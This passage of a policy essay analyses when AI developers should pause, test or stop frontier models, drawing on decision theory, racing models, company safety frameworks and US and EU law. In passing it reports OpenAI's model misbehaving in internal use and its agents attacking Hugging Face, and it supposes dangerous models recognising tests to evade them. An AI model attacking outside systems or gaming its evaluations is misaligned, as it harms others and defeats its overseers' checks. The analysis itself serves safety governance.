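| Both, with humanity's survival worth 1,400 years of one's own life | 16.3 years | 9.0% | 861 years | 90% |
| Survival of humanity | 37.7 years | 0.9% | 565 years | 95% |

The middle row is an invented compromise. Compared with Bostrom's goal, it lowers the life expectancy of people now alive by about 5% and roughly halves the chance of extinction. The exact figure of 9.4 years is therefore a poor guide for anyone who cares even moderately about later generations.

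Binder also points out that a government afraid of war might use a much higher λ for its own survival than humanity should. With λ at 1% a year, it would launch at a risk of about 9%. Publishing a new safety technique could then increase the danger to humanity if it lowered the risk just enough for that government to launch.

Bostrom left an analysis that includes future people for later work. In reply to a critic, he wrote that he would not argue that the narrower view, which leaves them out, "is the correct stance", and he defends it as one component of a more complete view. He also notes that his earlier work found that very long delays could be best if future people count. This is a fair defence of the exercise, but it rules out using the waits he calculates as policy advice on their own.

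The same critic objected that people now alive care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They may also want their children to be happy, or the world not to end. Bostrom replies that love for one's children is a reason to wait and love for one's parents is a reason to hurry, so family ties may roughly cancel out. This doesn't address the wish for the world to continue, which he agrees would need the separate analysis.

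Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can also stand for the expected share of people a launch would kill. The model therefore treats a launch that is certain to kill half of humanity the same as one with an even chance of killing everyone, although only the first is sure to leave survivors who could rebuild.

### If the burst of safety progress does not come

The case for building the system quickly and then pausing depends on researchers learning much faster once they have it. There is some evidence that they would. After OpenAI's long-running model misbehaved during internal use, the company built new tests from the incidents, which it could not have done without the model. But a more capable system may be harder to understand. Bostrom also assumes the burst of learning in his model rather than estimating it from past projects.

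Removing the burst can lengthen the pause. In the basic model, with a system that already exists, a risk of 50% and steady progress of 5% a year, the best wait is 8.8 years, compared with 1.3 years with the burst. If safety work achieved nothing, the developer should launch at once when the risk is below 97% and never otherwise. In both cases, pausing late loses its special advantage, because a year of safety work achieves the same before the system exists as afterwards.

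*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* calculates how much each month of pause reduces total risk, which depends on how fast safety knowledge grows during the pause. One case is a 12-month pause in which safety research achieves nothing. The paper also considers caps on monthly risk. In its main example, development without a pause would break every cap before the project finished, so the developer must pause and can do so only in certain months. A cap can therefore rule out the date when a pause would otherwise do the most good.

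Bostrom also worries that if a pause came too early, people would conclude it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Better chips and algorithms could accumulate during the pause, making progress more abrupt when it ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. His equations omit these risks, and he says that they do not support any particular policy by themselves. They also omit rivals, although he notes in his discussion that a leading developer's pause ends once a competitor catches up, unless the competitor also agrees to stop.

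### When launch is not a single event

All these models have one launch date, after which everyone either dies or gains a very long life. Bostrom accepts that the real process may be a series of gradual advances and releases, but expects the same considerations to apply. They do to some extent, because a developer can delay each step for as long as waiting reduces that step's risk faster than people lose its benefits.

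A single launch ties all the benefits to all the risk. If the steps can be separated, a developer might use an isolated system to look for new medicines and hold back everything else. Fewer people would then die during the wait, which would justify a longer pause before the riskier steps. In the first scenario with a risk of 50%, cutting deaths during the pause to their post-launch level would lengthen the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with a discount rate of 1.5%.

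A developer that launches in a single step also has no control over the system afterward. If it could withdraw the system after a limited first release, it would have a reason to make that release sooner, even though the full launch might come later.

Gradual progress also makes it harder to know when to pause. The burst of safety progress begins when "the system" exists, but a developer that trains a new model every few months never reaches an obvious starting point. The developer would have to judge which model was close enough to the final one to be worth pausing on, and might learn only later that it chose wrong.

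## Adjusting the timing when rivals do not wait

If a developer paused for as long as Bostrom's model sometimes advises, a competitor might release the same kind of system first. Economists use the term preemption for acting early because a rival may act first. The threat of preemption makes waiting less valuable because a developer that waits may lose the market, and its caution may not prevent the harm.

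The second effect is easy to add to the running example. Let q be the probability that a rival would cause the same harm anyway if the developer stopped a dangerous system. The net value of the check before internal use becomes:

**31.875 × (1 − q) − 4.75 − 4**

The harm prevented shrinks as q rises, but false alarms and the check itself cost as much as before. At a q of about 0.73, the check is worth nothing. The other checks lose their value sooner:

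| Check | Net value with no rival | Net value at q = 0.5 | Worth nothing at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim checkpoint | 13.2 | 1.3 | q = 0.55 |
| Before internal use | 23.1 | 7.2 | q = 0.73 |
| Before public release | 15.8 | 3.0 | q = 0.62 |
| After release | 4.2 | 0.7 | q = 0.59 |

The check before internal use remains the best option until it has no value, so in this example a rival affects whether to check but not when. That could change if a longer delay raised q by giving rivals more time.

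A fast rival makes q high only if it is likely to go ahead with a system that is dangerous in much the same way. A rival might also replace some of the benefits lost to a false alarm. If it did so with the same probability q, the check would keep its value to society until q reached about 0.85, though the developer would still lose the revenue.

These calculations treat q as fixed, but each side's choice may depend on what it expects the other to do. Game theory studies such choices.

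### Tan's suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all human cognitive work. Deploying costs I and wins a prize V if the system is safe, which has probability π. If it is unsafe, both players suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. Suppose the follower gets no share of the prize. The payoffs are then:

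- **Leader:** πV − (1 − π)D − I
- **Follower:** −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels when the player compares the two payoffs, and the player deploys when V is above I/π. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region" because players there deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so.

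With a cost of 1, a safety probability of 0.8 and a D of 100, players deploy once the prize exceeds 1.25, even though deployment has a positive expected return only above 26.25. At a prize of 10, the leader expects to lose 13 and the follower 20, so each would rather lead than follow. A planner who counted both players' losses would wait until the prize reached 51.25.

| Cost of catastrophe to each player | Players deploy above | Deployment pays the leader above | A planner would deploy above |
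|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 26.25 | 51.25 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 251.25 | 501.25 |

A worse catastrophe therefore widens the suicide region without deterring anyone. Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that makes people take the danger more seriously, would not slow the race by itself.

It might even speed the race up if each player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Leading then has an extra attraction, equal to D multiplied by the difference in safety, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". In the example, a player that thinks its system is safer by one percentage point gains a premium of 1, which is enough to cover the cost of deployment, so it would deploy even if there were no prize.

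Tan proposes two remedies. The first is to guarantee the follower about 49% of the prize, which would make players wait for the planner's threshold of 51.25. The second is a liability that falls only on the leader, which would work because it would not cancel out. Tan sets this liability at twice D, or 200 here, and admits that nobody could post that much collateral against global ruin, though smaller sums would still help. This figure assumes that the leader pays only if the system proves unsafe. But Tan also describes the leader forfeiting the collateral for deploying without a safety certificate, whether or not disaster follows. Because that penalty would be certain, it would need to be only 40.

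### What the cancellation depends on

The catastrophe cancels only if the rival is sure to deploy when the player holds back. Let q now be the probability that it would, and suppose that nobody gains or loses anything if neither deploys. The player then deploys when V is above:

**(I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D)/π**

| Chance that the rival deploys if this player waits | The player deploys above |
|---|---|
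| 100% | 1.25 |
| 99% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 3.75 |
| 50% | 13.75 |
| 0% | 26.25 |

A one in ten chance that the rival would hold back triples the threshold. The size of the catastrophe also matters again. With the same one in ten chance, raising D from 100 to 1,000 raises the threshold from 3.75 to 26.25. Tan's result is therefore exact only when a player is certain that its rival would not hold back, although a player that is nearly certain will behave much as Tan describes.

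The comparison also leaves out what either player could learn by waiting. In Tan's model, safety improves with research time, but the leader and the follower face the same risk because the model compares them at the same date. If the rival would deploy only after further research had raised its safety probability to 0.9, following would be less dangerous, and the player would again choose to wait when the prize is 13.75.

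The model also does not value the option to wait. Tan lets the prize fluctuate over time, as in Dixit and Pindyck's theory of investment, but the volatility does not enter either threshold. Tan acknowledges this and leaves that valuation to later work. The model can show how a rival removes a reason for waiting, but not how much waiting would be worth without the rival. Models that include volatility sometimes give different results. Tan cites work by Helen Weeds in which enough uncertainty makes both competitors delay.

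As Tan summarises it, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research organisation RAND, finds that rivals can also sustain mutual restraint when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. The race is then a coordination game, in which each side wants to do what the other does, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

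Tan attributes the disagreement to timing, because Abraham and colleagues study the choice before a race begins, whereas Tan assumes that the race is already under way. But Tan's own payoffs can produce a coordination game. Take a prize of 10, and suppose that if both players race, each has an even chance of leading. One player's expected payoffs are:

| This player | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
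|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 0 | −20 |
| Races | −13 | −16.5 |

In the suicide region of this version of the game, each player does best by matching its rival, whether that means racing or holding back, so mutual restraint could hold. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma only when the prize exceeds 26.25, because racing is then better whatever the rival does. Whether the players can escape the suicide region therefore depends on what each believes about the other, which depends partly on what each can see.

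### Racing until the risk outweighs the profit

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from a public exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

In their model, two firms develop a technology at the same speed until they choose to stop, and stopping is permanent. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Further development by whichever firm is ahead risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The risk comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so it disappears once both firms have stopped.

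A little more development raises all the firm's future profits by some percentage, and it puts all of them at risk. So the rule is:

**Continue while the proportional growth in profit exceeds the rate of disaster**

The firm continues development if another month would raise profits by 3% and carry a 2% risk of disaster. It calculates the 3% by assuming that its rival's technology will stop improving. When both firms reason this way, both advance, and neither gains the advantage it expected.

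In the model, firms still go only so far, provided that each sees at once when the other stops. Once the risk has caught up with the growth in profit, a firm knows that its rival would see it stop and prefer to stop too, so neither has a reason to go further.

That limit can be very late. In one illustration, development increases a firm's prize at a rate of 30% a year and also helps it take market share from its rival. The disaster rate starts at 20% a year and keeps rising. If the firms always split the market equally, they would stop after 1.0 year, with a 22% chance of disaster by then. Because they compete for shares, the leading firm stops between 1.9 and 3.5 years, and by 3.5 years the chance of disaster is 78%. Even though both firms are rational and can see each other perfectly, they may stop two and a half years later than they would if they could agree on a date.

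The result also assumes that the risk ends when development does. If the technology already built stays dangerous, a firm that stops is still exposed, so it compares the growth in its profits with the growth in the risk, not its level. Fudenberg and Koh show that a uniformly higher risk would then prolong the race, because the firms have less of a future to protect. This version may suit a world in which developers have already published dangerous weights.

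### Slow news and low trust

Suppose now that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a delay. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which continued racing brings disaster after a year on average. In multiples of a firm's current yearly profit, the outcomes are worth:

| Outcome | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10 |
| Both race until disaster | 1.18 |
| The firm stops and its rival never does | 0.74 |

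If the average delay in news is longer than 15 years, racing until disaster is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing its plan alone. Stopping together is also an equilibrium, so a long delay makes disaster possible but not certain. With shorter delays, both firms stop in every equilibrium, and they overshoot the safe date by less as the delay shrinks. The limit is as high as 15 years because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing.

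Distrust is more damaging. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be the kind that never stops, whatever it sees. If it puts the chance of a rival willing to stop at 8.3%, the results are:

| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | What happens |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 years | Two willing firms may stop at once or race until disaster |
| 0.56 to 2.3 years | They always race until disaster |
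| Less than 0.56 years | Stopping first can pay, so they may avoid disaster |

Cutting the delay in confirming that a rival has stopped from three years to one makes matters worse. With a three-year delay, a firm that kept racing until it had confirmation would face the risk of disaster for a long time, so it does better to stop on an agreed date. With a one-year delay, a firm that waits for confirmation faces that risk for less time, so each firm would rather see the other stop first, and neither stops. A firm gains by stopping first only when confirmation is faster still, because a willing rival will soon follow.

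This trap is fairly narrow, since faster news does harm in the example only if the chance of a willing rival is between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, better monitoring takes the firms straight from the first row to the third. But faster news can't fully make up for low trust. When the chance of a willing rival is 8.3%, two willing firms still have up to a 30% chance of racing until disaster even if news is instant, and below about 4.7% they always do.

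Tan describes a different way that monitoring can be dangerous. A leader with proof that its rival is years away from deployment can take its time, but a slower player with proof that its rival is nearly ready may rush to deploy an unsafe system first. Tan therefore wants governments to combine monitoring with sharing the prize. Fudenberg and Koh's trap would need a different remedy, such as a law requiring both firms to stop on the same date, which removes the choice to wait and see.

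### Choosing whether to tell rivals

Firms also control some of what their rivals learn. Buhai's real-options model treats release timing and disclosure as linked decisions, and a firm in the model may choose not to disclose.

In the running example, publishing an alarm could reduce or increase expected harm, depending on how a rival responds. Suppose the check before internal use raises an alarm and the developer stops. Without a rival, stopping would prevent an expected 375 of harm. If there is a 0.5 chance that a rival causes the same harm anyway, stopping prevents about 187. Publishing the alarm might frighten the rival into testing its own system and cut that chance to 0.3, which would prevent another 75 of expected harm. But it might also reveal that a powerful new ability is within reach. If the rival then hurried and the chance rose to 0.7, publishing would add 75 of expected harm.

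The developer also has private reasons to stay silent, since an alarm may worry its investors and customers. Outsiders cannot tell whether it is keeping a dangerous method secret or protecting its share price. A confidential report to a regulator would avoid some of the danger of public disclosure, but it would not give rivals the evidence that might persuade them to stop.

### Amodei's case for pacing

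These questions became a public dispute in autumn 2026. In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI companies to slow the growth of their models' abilities. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The 2023 proposals to pause had made little sense to him because researchers could not have learned much from the models of the time. He argues that current models are informative enough that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. This is a value-of-information argument, and it depends on what researchers would learn in those years.

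The plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, democratic countries would coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. The first step is the only one Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others. Embedded evaluators would reveal sooner what each company is doing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this helps if companies trust one another enough, but it can backfire in the narrow range where they have only a little trust.

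Trust may be a problem for this proposal in particular. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race. Competitors could suspect the leader of wanting to preserve its lead, even if its concern is genuine.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation that includes a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a developer may use a much more capable model to improve later ones. The wait would come after training and before an important kind of internal use, which is close to the best stage for a check in the running example. It would count as a check only if test results could prolong it.

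Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a reply for the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, estimates how much time such measures would gain:

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| A 60 to 90 day waiting period for every improved model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
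| The 14 day waiting period that Anthropic is trying, if it continued throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland expects a six-week delay to one large training run to postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though this is probably a slight underestimate. Research continues during the delay, so the developer keeps most of its lead and the world gains little time. The length of a pause is therefore a poor measure of either effect.

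### Pausing to find out what China will do

Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. His argument depends on two of Tan's assumptions, that the rival will probably continue if the United States stops and that coming second is very bad, but not on Tan's conclusion that players should race regardless of risk. Amodei believes careful developers can make the risk very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that building AI safely was impossible.

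The AI Futures Project disagrees about both the risk and China. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July the group called for delaying superintelligence until 2040. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States cannot do it alone. The group wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, partly to show China that the United States is serious, followed by negotiations. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

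This plan assumes the United States can learn how China will respond, whereas Tan's model fixes China's response in advance. It also needs a lead long enough to cover the negotiations. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further and argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. In the coordination game above, restraint is rational only for a country that expects the other to hold back, so much depends on whether each government could verify the other's restraint.

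### Whether one company should stop alone

In a parallel dispute about companies, Alexander (2026) argues in *Against SURA* that a safety-minded company need not "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" if the race would continue without it. His first choice is a global pause. If that fails, he wants what he calls "Plan C", in which the leading safety-minded companies pause together for as long as their lead over the next company lasts, use their most advanced models for safety research, and release them at the last possible moment.

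The case against stopping alone depends on q being high, so that one company would prevent little harm by stopping. Plan C also depends on safety research being most productive just before the end, as in Bostrom's model of pauses. At Bostrom's assumed rates, a two-month lead would remove about 18% of the risk and a six-month lead about 34%. The leaders would also have to know how close their rivals were and stop when the time came.

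Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that Plan C is in practice the same as racing, since in both cases people who think they are the good side accelerate to stay ahead. Tan's saviour premium supports the objection. If every developer thinks itself slightly safer than the others, each has a reason to hurry, and they cannot all be right. Alexander's preferences are less one-sided than Buterin's description implies. In a reply quoted by Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander again ranks a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause among safety-minded companies second. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, also rejects Alexander's case against stopping, but thinks the practical differences are smaller than they first appear.

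A company that stops racing can later resume. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause in which one company stops its frontier training, moves staff to safety work and products, and resumes if the pause does not lead others to stop. Stopping is permanent in Fudenberg and Koh's main model, which rules out such a pause, but their example can be extended to estimate the value of resuming.

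A firm that stops permanently and gets no response loses 0.44 (1.18 − 0.74). If it resumes after five weeks, it loses about 0.06. If the rival stops at once in response, the gain is 8.8 in either case. A permanent stop is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of such a response is above 4.7%, while a five-week pause needs a chance of only about 0.6%. The option to resume greatly reduces the loss when the rival does not respond, which supports Irving against anyone who judges unilateral pauses by the loss from a permanent stop.

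The pause still has to last long enough for rivals to notice and respond. If news of it takes two months on average to reach a rival, that rival has only a 45% chance of noticing a five-week pause before it ends. A rival that expects the company to resume soon may also decide not to stop. Fudenberg and Koh point out that threats to resume could help bring about an earlier stop, but could also prolong a race that would otherwise have ended.

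Irving argues that promising to pause if rivals do is not necessarily easier for a company than pausing first, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' behaviour, which companies rarely do. A company that pauses first avoids this problem until it has to decide whether to resume. Irving would let the company define its own pause, which makes the pause easier to begin but could make it harder for rivals to verify. Evaluators inside each company, as in the first step of Amodei's proposal, could supply some of the missing evidence, so the two proposals may work better together.

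## Turning the estimate into a rule for action

Researchers disagree widely about how dangerous the next frontier model will be, and a developer has to act before they agree. Value-of-information analysis can still help, because the best action is often the same across a wide range of risk estimates. The developer can calculate the risk level at which the best action changes, and then debate only whether the true risk is above or below it.

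### Break-even ranges

In the running example, a developer with a newly trained model can start using it internally, check it first, or stop without checking. The check catches 75% of dangerous models, wrongly flags 5% of safe ones and costs 4. Compared with going ahead unchecked, its value at any chance of danger, p, is:

**637.5p − 5(1 − p) − 4**

This is positive when p is above 1.4%. Compared with stopping, the check lets the developer use the safe models that pass, but it also lets through the dangerous ones that it misses:

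**95(1 − p) − 212.5p − 4**

This is positive when p is below 29.6%. The developer should therefore go ahead without a check when p is below 1.4%, check when it is between 1.4% and about 30%, and stop without testing when it is higher. At 30%, a model that passed would still have a 10% chance of being dangerous. That is so close to the 10.5% at which stopping is justified that going ahead after a pass would gain too little to cover the cost of the test. The check is worth most, 58.6, when p is 10.5%, where the developer would otherwise be indifferent between going ahead and stopping.

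A developer that has not yet started training should set the upper limit lower, at about 20%. Stopping at this check can no longer prevent 15% of the harm, but a developer that could still cancel the whole project has to count that 15% too.

The other inputs have break-even points as well. With p at 5% and everything else unchanged, the check is worth its cost in these ranges:

| Input | Value in the example | Range in which the check is worthwhile |
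|---|---|---|
| Loss from a dangerous system (L) | 1,000 | 275 to 8,100 |
| Benefit of a safe system (B) | 100 | 16 to 587 |
| Sensitivity (s) | 0.75 | Above 0.21 |
| False-alarm rate (f) | 0.05 | Below 0.29 |
| Remaining control (a) | 0.85 | Above 0.23 |
| Cost (c) | 4 | Below 27 |

Two advisers who put p at 2% and 25% disagree by a factor of more than 12, but both should recommend the check. If their estimates were 0.5% and 5%, they would disagree about whether to run it, and more research on p might be worth paying for. Each range assumes that the other inputs are right, so two errors that are tolerable alone can together make the check a waste of money.

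### When the stakes decide everything

Suppose a dangerous system would cause a loss of 10,000 instead of 1,000. The range of p in which the check is worthwhile falls to between 0.14% and 4.1%. At the original p of 5%, the advice changes from testing to stopping, although the evidence about the model and the test is the same.

A pass lowers the chance of danger only to 1.4%, and stopping is now justified at 1.2%, so the developer should stop whatever the result and the test is worth nothing. A slightly better test, with a sensitivity above 0.80, would have value. With a loss of 100,000, the sensitivity would have to be at least 0.98.

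For very large losses, both limits fall in inverse proportion to L. At an invented price of $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion. If the project's benefit were still $100 million, the developer should stop whenever the chance of extinction was above about one in 190 million. Nobody can estimate a probability that small for a new technology, so in practice the choice of L determines whether the developer stops.

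In a 2009 paper on catastrophic climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman found a more general form of this problem in "fat-tailed" risks, where the probability of a loss falls slowly as the loss gets larger. Suppose there is a 5% chance of losing 1,000, which adds 50 to the expected loss. If each tenfold larger loss is 100 times less likely, the next two add 5 and 0.5, and the total settles at about 56. If each is only five times less likely, the next two add 100 and 200, and the total grows without limit.

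Weitzman argued that fat tails are hard to avoid when there is little experience of extreme outcomes. Analysts then have to estimate how widely outcomes are spread, and their uncertainty about the spread raises the probability they assign to extremes. He combined this with the common economic assumption that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption falls toward zero. Under those conditions, society should give up almost unlimited wealth today for a little more protection. Weitzman did not take this result literally, and concluded that analysts have to cap the worst loss somewhere and that the answer may depend mostly on the cap.

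William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the result holds only if the tail is fat enough and the harm grows without limit as consumption falls towards zero. People accept small risks of death for modest gains, which suggests that they do not treat even their own deaths as an infinite loss. Society may also be able to learn and change course before the worst happens. This argument is weaker for a step such as publishing a model's weights, which leaves the developer with little control over the model.

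I find the reply convincing about the infinity, but the advice still depends on L. It changed in the running example, where every loss is finite. The argument also doesn't help when every option carries some chance of catastrophe, as when stopping might let a more reckless rival take the lead. An analyst should therefore publish the results for several values of L and say who chose them. Gibson and Tang suggest borrowing another practice from environmental regulation, a standardised measure of regulatory risk, which would at least make it harder to choose a new scale for each decision.

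### The parts of a rule

A break-even range tells a developer whether to run a check, but not what to do on the day the result arrives. A usable rule has seven parts, shown here for the check before internal use:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Training ends, or further training makes an old result out of date. |
| Test | Testers run a named set of tests with agreed access and effort, and with measured error rates. |
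| Pass mark | The model fails if its score implies more than a 10.5% chance of danger. |
| Deadline | The result is due in two weeks, and nobody uses the model before then. |
| Person who decides | A named safety officer decides, and sales managers cannot overrule the decision. |
| Default if the test is inconclusive | The model stays locked. |
| Conditions for resuming | The developer fixes the fault, and the model passes a new test that its trainers have not seen. |

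The deadline protects remaining control. If staff started using the model during testing, and control fell from 0.85 to 0.60 before the result came, the check's value would fall from 23.1 to 13.8.

The right default depends on what makes a test inconclusive. If safe and dangerous models were equally likely to produce an unclear result, the chance of danger would remain 5% and the developer could go ahead. But suppose 40% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones produced unclear results, perhaps because dangerous models were better at recognising tests. An unclear result would then raise the chance of danger to 17%, and the developer should stop. Stopping by default also gives the developer a reason to pay for a test that can give a clear result.

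OpenAI's pause in August 2026 had three of these parts, a trigger, a default and a condition for resuming, but the announcement named no deadline and no person who would decide. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. One way to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI treated the uncertain result as a reason for caution and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

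Anthropic may extend its latest delay in January, but an outsider cannot tell what result would lead it to do so. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and may wait longer if its progress by January is unsatisfactory. (The headline refers to a release, but Anthropic postponed training.) No incident prompted the decision. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, so it may use the time well.

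### Why the rule has to come first

A check's error rates no longer apply if managers can change the procedure after seeing the result. Suppose they may order up to two retests after an alarm and accept the first pass. Each retest might seem like reasonable diligence to them, but a dangerous model would then have to fail three times before anyone stopped it. If the tests' errors are independent, the share of dangerous models caught falls from 75% to 42%, and the net value of the check falls from 23.1 to 13.5.

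Pressure to go ahead is also strongest after an alarm, when the developer has paid for training and perhaps promised the model to customers. A rule written before the alarm doesn't remove that pressure, but it addresses the problem of options that nobody exercises by letting employees, directors and regulators see when the developer has departed from its plan.

Fixing everything in advance has drawbacks. In 2024 Anthropic stopped using predefined evaluations to decide whether a model was near a dangerous threshold. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in the changelog that such tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and that the most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve them in advance. The policy now relies on a written argument that the risk is low.

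This is a good reason not to choose tests years ahead, but a poor reason to leave the pass mark open until the scores arrive. When a developer adopts its policy, it could fix the deadline, the default and who makes the decision. It could then choose the tests and pass mark a few weeks before it examines a particular model. If the testers later found a better test, they could add it, as long as a pass on the new test did not automatically cancel a failure on the old one.

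### What company frameworks promise

Most large developers have published a framework for deciding when a model is too dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared 12 of them and found conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. Those counts are a year old and include versions that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since replaced.

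OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), as METR quotes it, requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability. For a model that reaches "Critical", it requires them during development, even if the company has no plans to release the model. The "Critical" rule can therefore stop a project before internal use, which is the best stage for a check in the running example.

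Anthropic used to make a broader promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. The current policy, version 3.4, promises a delay in only two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

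- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

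In both situations, q, the chance that a rival would cause the same harm anyway, is probably low, so the policy commits the company to stopping where stopping would prevent the most harm. Its weakness is that it commits the company to nothing when the company is unsure about its rivals, as companies in a race usually are. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and its current six-week delay shows that it sometimes does.

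The policy's reports often come too late to serve as checks. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, not with each release. If the company finds that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Where the policy requires outside review, the reviewers receive the report after the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. They then have 30 days to comment, so their review can stop a project only if the company waits for it or reverses its decision. The board and the trust that oversees Anthropic's mission must also approve a report that relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are as risky.

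Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also uses capability levels that call for protection. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judges the update an improvement but finds that it still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. All three companies can stop their own projects, and each decides for itself when its conditions are met.

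### What the law can stop

European rules go furthest. METR quotes a measure in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI that requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. Under the next measure, they may proceed with development, release or use only if they judge the risks acceptable. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. The developer makes the first judgement, but the Act allows the European Commission to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

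The American state laws mostly require disclosure:

| Law | What a large developer must do | Can the law stop a dangerous model? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, and summarise risk assessments by the time of release | No, but it can penalise a developer that breaks its own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, and file a disclosure statement | No, with similar penalties |
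| Illinois's SB 315 | The same, with a yearly outside audit from 2028 | No, because the audit covers compliance |

New York first enacted a stronger law in December 2025. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, describes that version as prohibiting deployments that pose risks of critical harm. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, which repealed and replaced the earlier text. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives the amended text, which instead lets a developer publish its risk assessments "before, or concurrently with" deployment. An assessment published on release day can inform the public, but it leaves no time for anyone outside the company to object before deployment.

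The amended law bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts. The law could therefore block a project because this statement is missing, even though it would not block one that failed a safety test.

These laws give some force to a company's own rules. In New York, a developer that breaks its framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California caps its penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A clear rule for stopping is easier to enforce than a promise of careful judgement, so developers unfortunately have an incentive to make vague promises. A New York developer can also change its framework and wait up to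 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

The fines are small compared with the stakes. If the units in the running example are millions of dollars, a developer that receives the whole benefit but bears only a tenth of the loss expects to gain about $18 million by ignoring an alarm before internal use. A $3 million fine would not deter it, though bad publicity might.

Illinois adds a yearly audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the law's main step beyond California and New York. In the Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors report whether a developer substantially complied with its duties, and their pay cannot depend on the findings. The audit could expose a developer that ignored its own pass mark. But it might come months after the release in question,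 and a developer could fully comply with a weak framework.

All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is easy to verify, but it could miss a model that reached the same abilities with less computing power. The laws also address internal use to some extent. New York and Illinois require large developers to send regulators summaries of their risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months. A model could be used internally for most of that time before a regulator heard about it.

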